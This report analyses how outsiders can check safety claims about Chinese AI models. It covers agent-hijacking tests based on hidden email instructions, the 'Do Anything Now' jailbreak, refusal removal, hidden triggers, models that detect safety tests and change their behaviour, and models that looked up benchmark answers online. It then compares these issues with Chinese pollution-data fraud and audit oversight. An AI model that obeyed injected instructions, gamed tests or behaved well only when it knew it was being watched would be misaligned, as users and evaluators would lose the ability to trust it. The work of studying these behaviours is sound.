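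The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The network also had no active defenders and was built with a way in, so the one success shows only that the model could attack a small, weakly defended company.

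CAISI also measures political censorship, by asking models questions about China and counting how many of the Party's talking points they agree with. The results depend heavily on language. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking almost four times as aligned with the Party in Chinese as in English, and found minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. Testing the model only in English would therefore miss most of the problem. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports lower figures from the earlier DeepSeek evaluation. V3.1 followed misleading talking points in 5 percent of English answers and 12 percent of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models. CAISI later expanded its list of questions, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

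CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so the censorship it found was in the model, not in a filter on DeepSeek's website. Anyone who downloaded the model would get the same censorship.

### Where the figure of 12 times comes from

Critics of Chinese AI often quote a figure from the 2025 evaluation. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington policy institute, Remler (2026) writes that agents based on DeepSeek are "12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than their U.S. counterparts".

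The number applies to R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure DeepSeek model it tested. Remler doesn't name the version in his summary, although DeepSeek had released a preview of V4 Pro two months before his report came out.

CAISI was measuring agent hijacking. In this kind of test, a user gives an AI agent an ordinary task, such as summarising the morning's emails. The tester has hidden an instruction in one of the emails, for example to send the user's login codes to a stranger, and counts a hijacking if the agent obeys it. The test runs in a simulated workspace with invented emails and documents.

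The figure therefore measures how easily a third party can trick an agent into working against its user. It doesn't show that DeepSeek's agents attack users on their own initiative, or that they are 12 times more likely to help a criminal who asks openly. CAISI tested compliance with openly malicious requests separately, using jailbreaks.

The ratio also doesn't show the underlying rates. Ticong reports that a DeepSeek agent tried to send out login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for American models, a ratio of about nine. For phishing emails, Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives 48 percent for DeepSeek V3.1 and zero for the leading American model, so no ratio can be calculated. Ratios with such small denominators are unstable. If the American rate for login codes had been 2 percent, the ratio would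 have doubled without any change in DeepSeek's behaviour. In its earlier work on hijacking, CAISI itself recommended looking at the results for each task as well as the average.

American agents can be hijacked too. In a public contest that CAISI describes, attackers hijacked all 13 frontier models at least once. By July 2026, at least one Chinese model had become much harder to hijack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it. The figure of 12 fairly summarizes how one DeepSeek model compared with a few American ones in 2025, but it is a poor description of Chinese models in general.

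### What open weights allow

If Z.AI disagreed with CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, its engineers, or anyone else with enough computing power, could run the same weights on the same public benchmarks and publish their own scores. CAISI describes its setup in enough detail for this, including the compressed version of the model it used, the settings and the limits on how much text the model could process.

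Small choices in how a test is set up can raise or lower a model's score. Z.AI recommends a particular prompt for mathematics questions, and CAISI found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. To guard against setup errors, CAISI first reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores. Even so, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 about 21 percent on ExploitBench in one July report and 24 percent in the next, so a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

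UK AISI and CAISI finished testing Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, so outsiders could not at first repeat the test on their own machines. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed, but the comparison with American models is still hard to check. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top American models averaged 76.2 percent but that the testers didn't name them. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, the best model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had scored 57.2 percent on the same benchmark. The unnamed models must have been newer or run differently.

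CAISI used mostly public benchmarks to measure GLM-5.2's capabilities, and private ones to test whether attackers could hijack it and whether it refused dangerous requests about hacking and biology. Like CAICT, CAISI has good reasons to keep some questions private, but this makes its safety scores much harder for outsiders to check than its capability scores. Outsiders can write similar questions, but if they get a different result, nobody will know whether the questions or the testers caused the difference.

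### What the weights leave out

Many people use a Chinese model through the developer's website or API without downloading it. CAISI warns that tests of Z.AI's own service might give different results from its tests of the weights, especially on security and safeguards. Baptista and Chen report, for example, that Z.AI's protections for GLM-5.3 include systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

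CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards without extra filters, as a company would run the model on its own servers, but tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get. The comparison is sensible for a buyer choosing between them, but part of the difference in results may come from the filters rather than the models. A Chinese developer could fairly object if someone used the results to argue that its training was worse.

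At least one result suggests that hosting doesn't solve the problem. In *Security Stress Test*, the research group FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official API, using three methods that needed no advanced expertise. The methods succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of attempts. The model not only complied but answered nearly as competently as before the attack.

Refusals are a weak barrier to a criminal who downloads a model's weights, even if the model has a perfect refusal score, because people can alter the weights to remove its tendency to refuse, a technique called abliteration. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place and notes that its results therefore give only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

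Outsiders can also learn little from the weights about how the developer made the model, because nobody can recover all the training documents from them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. An outsider might find hints of this in a model's answers, but would need the developer's records to establish how much output from American models was in the training data and whether the developer had put it there deliberately. The same records would show whether the developer had removed dangerous biology papers from that data.

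The committee also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. For example, a developer, or someone who has tampered with the training data, could give a model a hidden trigger, so that it behaves normally until it sees a particular phrase. If the phrase were ten random lower-case letters, there would be about 141 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a day would need almost 390,000 years to try them all. Researchers can look for traces of a trigger in the model's weights, but finding none would not prove that none exists. None of the tests described here found a trigger in a Chinese model, and the same doubt applies to American models.

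Foreign testers cannot test models that a company hasn't released. In August 2026, Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Foreign testers had to wait too, and they may never get to test the abilities that MiniMax withheld from the public version of M4, or a model that a company uses only to write its own code.

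Foreign governments can be slow to assess Chinese models even when the weights are available. Remler complains that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release. He wants an assessment of national security risks within 72 hours. CAISI and UK AISI came closer with Kimi K3, reporting a week after its launch, but they had run only a selection of cyber tests. That deadline would favour tests that software can run and mark quickly over slower work on biological weapons or on how agents behave during long tasks.

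### Why a failure proves more than a pass

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show how much a good result depends on how the tester asks. CAISI sent the model 30 plainly malicious requests for help with hacking. It refused most of them, even when CAISI added jailbreaks. Then, in ten other tasks, CAISI gave it tools and flawed software and asked it to build an exploit, without saying that the purpose was criminal. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of these. A report with only the first result would have made the model's safeguards look strong.

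The hijacking results have a similar weakness. GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack, but real attackers can invent new ones. CAISI therefore also used software that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models.

Low capability scores need the same caution. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of similar flaws, the true success rate could be as high as 7 percent. That rate would matter because a criminal needs to succeed only once, and better tools or a larger budget could raise it.

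### Models that recognise a test

A pass is even less informative if the model recognised that it was being tested. Neo Research, a private laboratory in Singapore, tried to measure how often this happens. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo used a version of Anthropic's misalignment test, which puts a model in a fictional situation that threatens its goals or continued operation to see whether it misbehaves. The score is the share of cases in which the model recognised the test and adjusted its response. A model's written reasoning can reveal that it recognised the test, for instance by mentioning that the situation looks invented.

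Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent. The table shows what the scores could mean for a hypothetical model that misbehaves in 10 percent of all test cases. Neo did not calculate the last column.

| Model | Neo's score for evaluation awareness | Highest possible rate of misbehaviour in the other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Nearly 80 percent | About 50 percent |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60 percent | 25 percent |
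| GLM 5.1 | 39 percent | 16 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17 percent | 12 percent |

If Kimi K2.6 recognises the test in 60 of 100 cases and misbehaves in ten, all ten could come from the 40 cases in which it didn't recognise the test, a rate of 25 percent. In general, the highest possible rate of misbehaviour in unrecognised cases is the overall rate divided by the share of cases that are unrecognised. If those cases resemble real use, the model could misbehave two and a half times as often in practice as its reassuring score of 10 percent suggests. The true rate could also be lower.

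DeepSeek's low score is less reassuring than it looks. Neo's researchers attributed it to weaker reasoning, saying that V4 Pro recognised the fictional scenario but didn't consistently act on this. Concordia AI also found frequent evaluation awareness in a later version of V4 Pro. All four scores may also be too low, since they exclude any awareness that a model doesn't write down.

An American model scored highest on evaluation awareness, so the behaviour is not a Chinese tactic for deceiving foreign testers. It weakens test results from CAISI, CAICT and the developers alike. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

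If a model suspects that it is being tested, some results are weakened more than others. The most affected are tests of how an agent behaves when it could deceive its operator or resist shutdown, because they are meant to show what the model does when it thinks the situation is real. Jailbreak tests that a model fails are the least affected, since instructions for making malware work just as well even if the model suspected that a researcher was asking.

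### The testers' interests

CAISI belongs to a government that regards China as its main rival in AI. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's tasks under President Trump's AI Action Plan include evaluating Chinese models and looking for "malign foreign influence". CAISI is also the American AI industry's main contact in the government, so it works with the companies whose models it compares with Chinese ones.

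These interests probably affect the choice of tests and headlines more than the scores. CAISI has published several results that don't suit an anti-Chinese agenda. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. In 2025 it found DeepSeek more expensive to use than a comparable American model, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than American models of similar capability. When it checked for cheating on a hacking benchmark, it caught OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 looking up solutions online but found no such cases among the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked.

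The White House can still influence what the public sees. CAISI published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 weeks after officials reportedly told it to pause publication, so either the pause was short or it didn't cover Chinese models. Britain's involvement in the Kimi K3 test is some protection against political slant, since a second government would have had to accept a distorted result. But Britain is a close American ally, and the test covered only one kind of risk.

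Policy institutes and politicians have taken firmer positions than the testers. Remler calls Chinese AI systems "a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security". The House committee compares them with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and recommends building an American alternative. An article in Just Security proposes a standard for trustworthy models and argues that no Chinese model would come close to passing. One criterion is that a model must not be ideologically aligned with a foreign adversary, and any model that satisfies China's content rules is likely to fail it. On the other criteria, the claim looks too sweeping, because GLM-5.2 resists known hijacking attacks.

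The Chinese objection is that such reports decide their conclusion in advance. In September 2026 the Chinese journal 文化纵横 published a translation of Remler's report with a critical introduction, *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). The introduction says that the report doesn't represent objective fact and that readers should approach it critically. It argues that American hawks fear losing the power they get from controlling the world's technology, and that they use talk of security threats to lobby their government to suppress China.

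That reasonably describes why some Americans want these results, and it is good advice to read a policy institute's summary critically. But the introduction doesn't dispute any particular measurement. A Chinese laboratory that thought the 94 percent jailbreak figure was wrong could download R1-0528, try common jailbreaks on it and publish the answers.

### Results that others have reproduced

The best protection against a tester's bias is a similar result from someone who doesn't share it, so DeepSeek's weakness against jailbreaks is the best-supported finding. FAR.AI and Neo Research, neither of which is a government body, both found it in V4 Pro. Neo used "Do Anything Now", a prompt that had been circulating for three years. Concordia AI, working for DeepSeek itself, found large drops in safety under attack. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University built a modified version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe,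 which Huawei says resists jailbreaks better. They would have had little reason to build it if the original had been robust.

Not every Chinese model has this weakness. Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max resisted the old prompt in Neo's tests. But CAICT's own tests also found high risks in Chinese models, according to ChinAI.

Testers with different interests also agree that DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind the American frontier, though their estimates of the gap differ. CAISI estimates that it was eight months behind in overall capability. Neo estimates that it was three to six months behind Anthropic's Mythos in cyberattacks, which is consistent with DeepSeek's own assessment when it launched the model. These estimates don't contradict each other because they cover different skills.

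China's own rules support the findings on censorship. The national standard gives political content the most keywords and test questions, so it would be surprising if Chinese models showed no sign of censorship. The exact percentages are less certain because they depend on what CAISI counted as a talking point.

The 12-fold difference in hijacking has the least support, because none of these groups repeated CAISI's comparison. Fangcun AI, the Chinese safety firm, found that a later DeepSeek model obeyed deceptive instructions in long tasks, which is consistent with CAISI's finding but doesn't provide a ratio.

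### Which safety claims an outsider can check

The table applies to an outsider who has no help from the developer or the Chinese authorities and no new technical means of inspecting a company's computers.

| Claim about a Chinese model | Can an outsider check it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses openly dangerous requests | Yes, for one version | Send requests with and without jailbreaks, to both the weights and the hosted service |
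| It doesn't repeat official political narratives | Yes | Ask the same questions in several languages, including Chinese |
| The developer's published test scores are right | Mostly, if the weights and questions are public | Rerun the tests with the developer's settings |
| It can't give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | An outsider can disprove this but not prove it | Test its abilities after removing its refusals |
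| Attackers can't hijack its agents | An outsider can disprove this but not prove it | Try known attacks, then attacks tailored to the model |
| The hosted service is as safe as the downloaded model | Partly | Run the same tests on both and repeat them after updates |
| It won't resist shutdown or deceive its operator in real use | Only weakly | Run realistic agent tests and look for signs that it recognised them |
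| It has no hidden triggers | An outsider can disprove this but not prove it | Search its behaviour and weights for triggers |
| The developer kept dangerous material out of the training data | Hardly | Test what the model knows; confirmation requires the developer's records |
| Officials reviewed this exact version before launch | No | The public filing list doesn't identify the weights |
| The developer's unreleased and internal models are safe | No | Only the developer can give access |

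## What checks on Chinese pollution data, company audits and food safety have shown

Outsiders can't compare CAC's filing decisions with independent tests of the same models. In some other fields, researchers and foreign inspectors have checked Chinese assurances against a separate measure. Air pollution offers the most data, since cities reported it every day for years while satellites recorded the haze over them.

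### City reports at the "blue-sky" cutoff

China began publishing a daily air pollution index for its major cities in 2000. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day". As Chen, Jin and colleagues explain in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, from 2003 a city needed at least 80 percent blue-sky days to qualify for a national environmental award, and from 2007 it needed 85 percent.

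The count also affected officials' chances of promotion. Under the rules for 2006 to 2010, a city scored nothing for air quality if fewer than 30 percent of its days were blue-sky days, the full 20 points if more than 85 percent were, and a proportional score in between. Within that range, each extra blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point. A day just over the pollution limit hurt a city's score as much as a day of thick smog, so officials could raise the score most easily by slightly underreporting pollution on days that narrowly missed the cutoff.

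Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for signs of this in daily data from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010, including confidential figures for each pollutant. If readings are honest, the number of days at each pollution level should change smoothly around the cutoff, because no city can control the weather and all its polluters precisely enough to land just below it. For example, if a city had 20 days just below the cutoff and 20 just above, and officials lowered half of the higher readings, it would report 30 and 10. They tested whether each city had a gap too large to be due to chance.

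Ghanem and Zhang found suspicious patterns in the reported readings for PM10 (particles no more than 10 micrometres across) in 61 cities, 55 percent of the sample. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among them, but Shanghai was not. Chance would explain only about six such cities. They found no similar evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day counted as clean. Suspicious reports were also more likely on clear days with little wind, when a good score would have looked believable.

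Ghanem and Zhang call this evidence suggestive. Cities sometimes closed factories temporarily to meet their targets. This would produce many days below the cutoff, but probably not a sharp jump exactly at the cutoff. The test would also miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, and it can't show how much pollution officials hid.

### When the monitors reported directly to Beijing

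A change in the monitoring system later made it possible to estimate how much pollution had been hidden. Local environmental bureaus had been collecting the readings and sending them to the central authorities, who didn't validate them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. From 2012, the government connected the monitors to a national network that published readings in real time and raised an alert when those from neighbouring stations were inconsistent.

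Chinese cities switched to automated pollution reporting on different dates. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared reported PM10 just before and just after each switch, at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose immediately by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average level after the switch. The cities were still using the same PM10 instruments, and satellite measurements of haze showed no change, so officials had most likely been under-reporting before the switch.

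The researchers could examine 74 cities individually, and found a statistically significant rise in 33. In 12 cities the estimated rise was more than 75 micrograms. Under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities, whereas Ghanem and Zhang had found stronger signs of manipulation in richer ones. The two studies measured different things. Ghanem and Zhang measured the strength of the evidence that a city was adjusting its near misses, while Greenstone and colleagues measured total under-reporting. Poorer cities may have lowered their numbers more generally, not only for near misses.

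Residents seem to have acted on the new information. Online searches for anti-haze masks tripled after the switch, and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 percent. The government was also publicising air pollution more at the time, so the corrected numbers may explain only part of these increases.

Automation made it harder to alter readings after they were taken, so some officials interfered with the measurement itself. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) describes the arrest of five environmental officials in Xi'an who had stuffed cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors. China's top court and prosecutors then made tampering with monitoring equipment a crime. Some consultants had also begun to specialise in faking emissions data. ABFER's *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), slides on a newer study, describes evidence that collusive ties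 formed after a reform and led to more under-reporting.

### The US embassy's monitor

In 2008, the US embassy in Beijing began posting hourly readings of PM2.5, or fine particles, on Twitter. Consulates in Shanghai, Guangzhou, Chengdu and Shenyang later did the same. China's own index did not include PM2.5 until the government revised its standards in 2012.

According to Greenstone and colleagues, the embassy's readings were more detailed than the official ones and typically higher, which led the public to doubt the official figures. They describe the tighter standards and the automatic network as attempts to win back public trust. But the 2008 Beijing Olympics and celebrities' posts about air quality also drew attention to air pollution, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the embassy caused.

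The embassy's monitor was poor evidence against any particular official reading, because it stood in one place and measured a different pollutant. But no Chinese official could edit its readings, which is also true of CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models. Years later, researchers used the diplomatic monitors to check official data. Greenstone and colleagues found no significant jump in the consulates' readings when the Chinese stations switched to automatic reporting. *Local Monitoring Stations Under-report Air Pollution in China*, published in Respiratory Therapy, describes a separate analysis that found statistically significant differences between local government stations and American ones in five cities.

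### Beijing's interest in the truth

The central government spent heavily to stop its own officials from misleading it. The monitoring network was expected to cost more than two billion yuan (about US$300 million). In 2015 the environment ministry also announced a two-year investigation of falsified air data, according to Dialogue Earth.

The central government (the principal) sets targets and promotes the local officials (its agents) who meet them, but it depends on those officials to report their own results. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. If a mayor can get credit for clean air by changing the pollution figures, the government promotes the wrong people and doesn't know where the pollution is.

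The best argument for trusting Chinese AI assurance despite the lack of independent watchdogs is probably that national leaders would have to deal with the consequences if a provincial office passed a dangerous model to please a local company. This gives them good reason to want honest tests and to punish anyone who deceives them, even if no newspaper or campaign group gets involved.

However, the central government also decides what to measure. In 2000, as growing car use made the air standards harder to meet, the national regulator removed nitrogen oxides from the pollutants it judged cities on and loosened the limits for nitrogen dioxide and ozone. A city could then report honestly and still leave out much of the harm. Honest scores on the national AI standard would have the same weakness, because the standard has no separate category for frontier risks.

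The government can also want accurate information without wanting to share it. Ghanem and Zhang needed confidential data for their test. The public list of filings could look the same as it does now even if CAC knew exactly which models were dangerous. Correction can also be slow. The automatic network arrived more than a decade after cities began their daily reports.

### Public and private complaints

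Chinese citizens can sometimes push local officials to act on information that the government already has. The environment ministry's automatic system publishes hourly emissions data from major polluting plants, which produce more than 75 percent of China's industrial emissions. Anyone can see when a plant exceeds the limit, but local regulators don't always punish the plant.

For an experiment that ran from May to December 2020, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, randomly assigned all 24,620 plants in this system to groups. When a plant in one group broke the limit, a volunteer complained privately to the regulator or the company. When a plant in another group did, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and tagged the local regulator. The team filed no complaints about a third group.

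| Group | Plants in violation on an average day, per 1,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | About 9 | |
| Private complaints | About 7 | Down 24 percent |
| Public complaints | Between 3 and 4 | Down 62 percent |

Public complaints also reduced the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2 percent. The team found no sign that the plants faked their data in response, or that nearby plants polluted more because regulators were busy.

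The researchers tested the effect of publicity by paying a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts. Regulators were 40 percent more likely to reply to these posts than to the others, and nearly 65 percent more likely to inspect the plant. Officials had told the team that local politicians pressed them to be lenient with important employers, but that protests could end their careers. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints shifted regulators' attention from economic growth towards preventing unrest.

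This is strong evidence that public scrutiny can work in China, even when it names companies. But the volunteers had favourable conditions. Three environmental groups recruited them, and the central government encouraged such complaints. *Public participation in governance strengthens pollution enforcement*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief on the experiment, stresses that they used officially sanctioned channels. They relied on the state's own readings and limits, and they didn't accuse the central government of anything.

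An AI watchdog would have no such readings to quote, because CAC doesn't publish models' test scores. If it did, complaints about named models might well have some effect, though perhaps less than complaints about factories, since officials responded to those out of fear of unrest. Most ordinary complaints about pollution during the experiment concerned bad smells or dirty water near people's homes, and a model's ability to help with a cyberattack is much harder for the public to notice.

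### American inspectors and Chinese audit firms

Investors who buy shares in a Chinese company on an American exchange rely on its auditor, which is often a Chinese or Hong Kong firm. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, inspects auditors of US-listed companies in more than 50 jurisdictions. For years the Chinese authorities obstructed its inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong, and more than a decade of negotiations failed to secure full access, according to Rappler (2023).

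In 2020 the US Congress passed a law barring companies from trading on American markets if China blocked inspections of their auditors for three years in a row. Congress later shortened this to two years. About 200 companies were at risk, and in August 2022 China's securities regulator and finance ministry signed an agreement.

The PCAOB (2022) set three conditions for full access. It had to be able to choose the firms and audits without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete working papers and keep what it needed, and interview anyone involved. It then tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks. They chose eight audits by two firms, deliberately including kinds that China had treated as off limits, such as audits of large state-owned companies. The authorities handed over every document without redactions.

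The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits: all four by KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and three of four by PwC in Hong Kong. In each of the seven, they concluded that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its work, which doesn't mean that the company's accounts were false. The inspectors looked for risky audits, so seven out of eight isn't an estimate of the deficiency rate for Chinese audits in general. The PCAOB reported similar results from first inspections in other countries, which suggests that the main problem was the lack of earlier inspections rather than anything peculiar to China.

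Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), stressed that the PCAOB's 2022 decision concerned its access to the audit firms, not the quality of their work. Similarly, an AI developer that opens its records to an outside tester makes its claims easier to check, but the tester may still find them wrong.

Access has lasted, though some American officials doubt its quality. In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that the PCAOB's new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, as Roland reports in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026). In October, PCAOB chair Demetrios Logothetis made his first visit to China and watched inspections in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The American side insisted that it wasn't lowering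 its inspection standards for China and that cooperation depended on continued full access, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

The case shows that Chinese authorities will sometimes let foreigners see records they have called sensitive, if the consequences of refusing are serious enough. The threat worked because the companies wanted something only the United States could provide. An AI developer that earns its money in China and gives its model weights away would have much less to lose.

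### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, in China and elsewhere. An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows that this can badly distort the results. Factories there with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 of these factories in 2009 and 2010 and sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors put 73 percent of factories just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, while the engineers put 19 percent there. Factories often paid less for an audit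 than it would have cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

For about half the factories, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers recheck a fifth of their readings without warning. In the second year they also paid more for accurate work. Auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

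The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Concordia AI's contract with DeepSeek included a fixed fee, but DeepSeek still chose its assessor and paid it directly.

India has competitive elections and many independent newspapers and campaign groups, and Gujarat's High Court had created the audit system. None of this prevented widespread false reporting. Independent civil society can help expose a bad audit, but it doesn't remove an auditor's reasons for writing one.

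### The melamine scandal

In 2008, infant formula from Sanlu, then China's biggest producer of milk powder, poisoned babies across the country. The formula contained melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics. Common protein tests measure nitrogen rather than protein itself, and melamine is rich in nitrogen, so it makes watered-down milk appear to contain enough protein.

East Asia Forum and the South China Morning Post's *Food safety standards improved after crisis tarnished nation's image* show how long the warnings took to reach the public.

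| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | Sanlu receives its first complaint about kidney problems |
| May 2008 | Sanlu's managers hold their first meeting about the problem |
| 16 July | Gansu province tells the Health Ministry about children with kidney stones who drank the same brand |
| 2 August | Fonterra, the New Zealand company that owns 43 percent of Sanlu, learns of the problem; Sanlu says it tells the city government |
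| 8 September | New Zealand's government warns Beijing; the provincial government says the city told it only that day |
| 10 and 11 September | Chinese media report on melamine, and a full recall begins |

Fonterra had tried and failed to get local officials to order a recall, and Sanlu had begun a secret one. At least six babies died and about 300,000 fell ill, according to the NZ Herald.

Official inspection had already failed. Since 2000, the government had exempted certain food products from inspection to help companies it considered high-quality and competitive. It abolished the exemptions after the scandal, as Dairy Foods' *Chinese milk scandal broadens* (2008) reports. Once the authorities knew what to look for and wanted to find it, they worked quickly. On 16 September, eight days after New Zealand's warning, the national regulator named 22 dairy companies involved in the scandal,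 about a fifth of the country's producers, according to Global Voices' *China Poisonous Milk Scandal 2008*.

The case only partly supports the argument that Beijing wants accurate local information. If the official accounts are true, the city kept the problem from the province for five weeks, and the central government later dismissed the mayor. But the Health Ministry had known about the sick children since July. It says it didn't establish the cause until 1 September, but many observers suspect that officials kept quiet to protect the Beijing Olympics in August. National leaders may generally want accurate information but find it inconvenient at politically sensitive times.

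A new food safety law came into force in June 2009, but it didn't end the secrecy. Melamine turned up again in products from Shanghai Panda, and an insider said the government had been investigating the company since September 2009, months before the public heard about it (Food Safety News, 2010).

### Where the comparison with AI fails

City officials, diplomats and satellite researchers can all report particle pollution in micrograms per cubic metre, so a large gap between two measurements of the same air needs an explanation. AI risk has no agreed unit, so a disagreement between two testers, such as the one between CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab about cyber risk, doesn't show that either falsified its results.

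Researchers also caught the cities by finding patterns in a large number of reports, up to 410,000 daily records in Ghanem and Zhang's case. The worst AI failures may be rare or never have happened, so there is no long record of outcomes to compare with official assurances. Even if the CAC published every model's score on the national standard, a cluster just above the 90 percent pass mark would be hard to interpret, because a developer can honestly improve its model and repeat the test until it passes.

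A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so testing one is more like auditing a factory than measuring a city's air, which doesn't change when someone measures it. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its pollution controls for the day. The unannounced rechecks partly solved that problem, but a tester can't easily surprise a model that checks every request for signs of a test.

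Open-weight models are easier to check than air quality in one respect. A laboratory that has kept a model's weights can repeat a test on exactly the same model years later, whereas nobody can go back and measure Beijing's air on a particular day in 2005.

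## Ways to verify safety claims without trusting the institution

Researchers caught the false pollution reports in Gujarat by paying other engineers to repeat the measurements. This method works only if people trust the second set of engineers. Computer scientists have proposed ways to check the results of AI tests that require much less trust in whoever ran them. These methods would help most with models that outsiders can't download and tests whose questions must stay secret, since anyone can already repeat a public test on an open-weight model.

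### An attestable audit, step by step

Suppose CAICT wants to test a Chinese company's closed model with secret coding questions. The company won't share the weights because they are its main asset, and CAICT won't share the questions because the company could train the model on them. A Brazilian bank considering the model doesn't fully trust either CAICT or the company.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a way round this. It relies on an enclave (formally, a trusted execution environment), a sealed section of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts. Even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or change what happens inside. CAICT's audit would go like this:

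1. CAICT and the regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The enclave starts up from published software and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a record of both, using a secret key that nobody can extract from it.
3. The company and CAICT check the signature against the chip maker's public key, and check that the software is the version they expected. The company then encrypts the model and CAICT encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can open them.
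4. The enclave runs the test in an isolated area, so that neither the model nor the test program can interfere with the rest of the process. It produces a single overall score.
5. The enclave calculates a hash of the model, the test program and the questions. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The chip signs a record containing the fingerprints and the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

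The method can also cover use after the audit. When the bank sends the model a question, the company runs the model in another enclave, which stops if the model's fingerprint doesn't match the one in the log. Each answer comes back with a signed record linking it to the audited model. If an answer turns out to be dangerous, the bank can take that record to a regulator.

### What the signature proves

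The signed record proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. CAICT couldn't have raised the score as a favour, and the company couldn't have submitted a more cautious model than the one it sells. If two companies' records contain the same fingerprint for the questions, neither company got an easier test.

Fingerprints would be useful even without enclaves. CAC's public list doesn't identify the weights that officials reviewed. If CAC added a fingerprint to each entry, anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model could check whether their copy matched the listed version. They would still have to take CAC's word that officials had tested that version.

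The bank would see only the fingerprint of the test questions. In this design, the auditor and the regulator choose the test, and in China both would normally belong to the state. A signed pass on the national standard could be genuine even if the test had no questions about nerve agents. CAICT could reduce this problem by publishing questions once it stopped using them, because anyone could then compare them with the fingerprint in the log.

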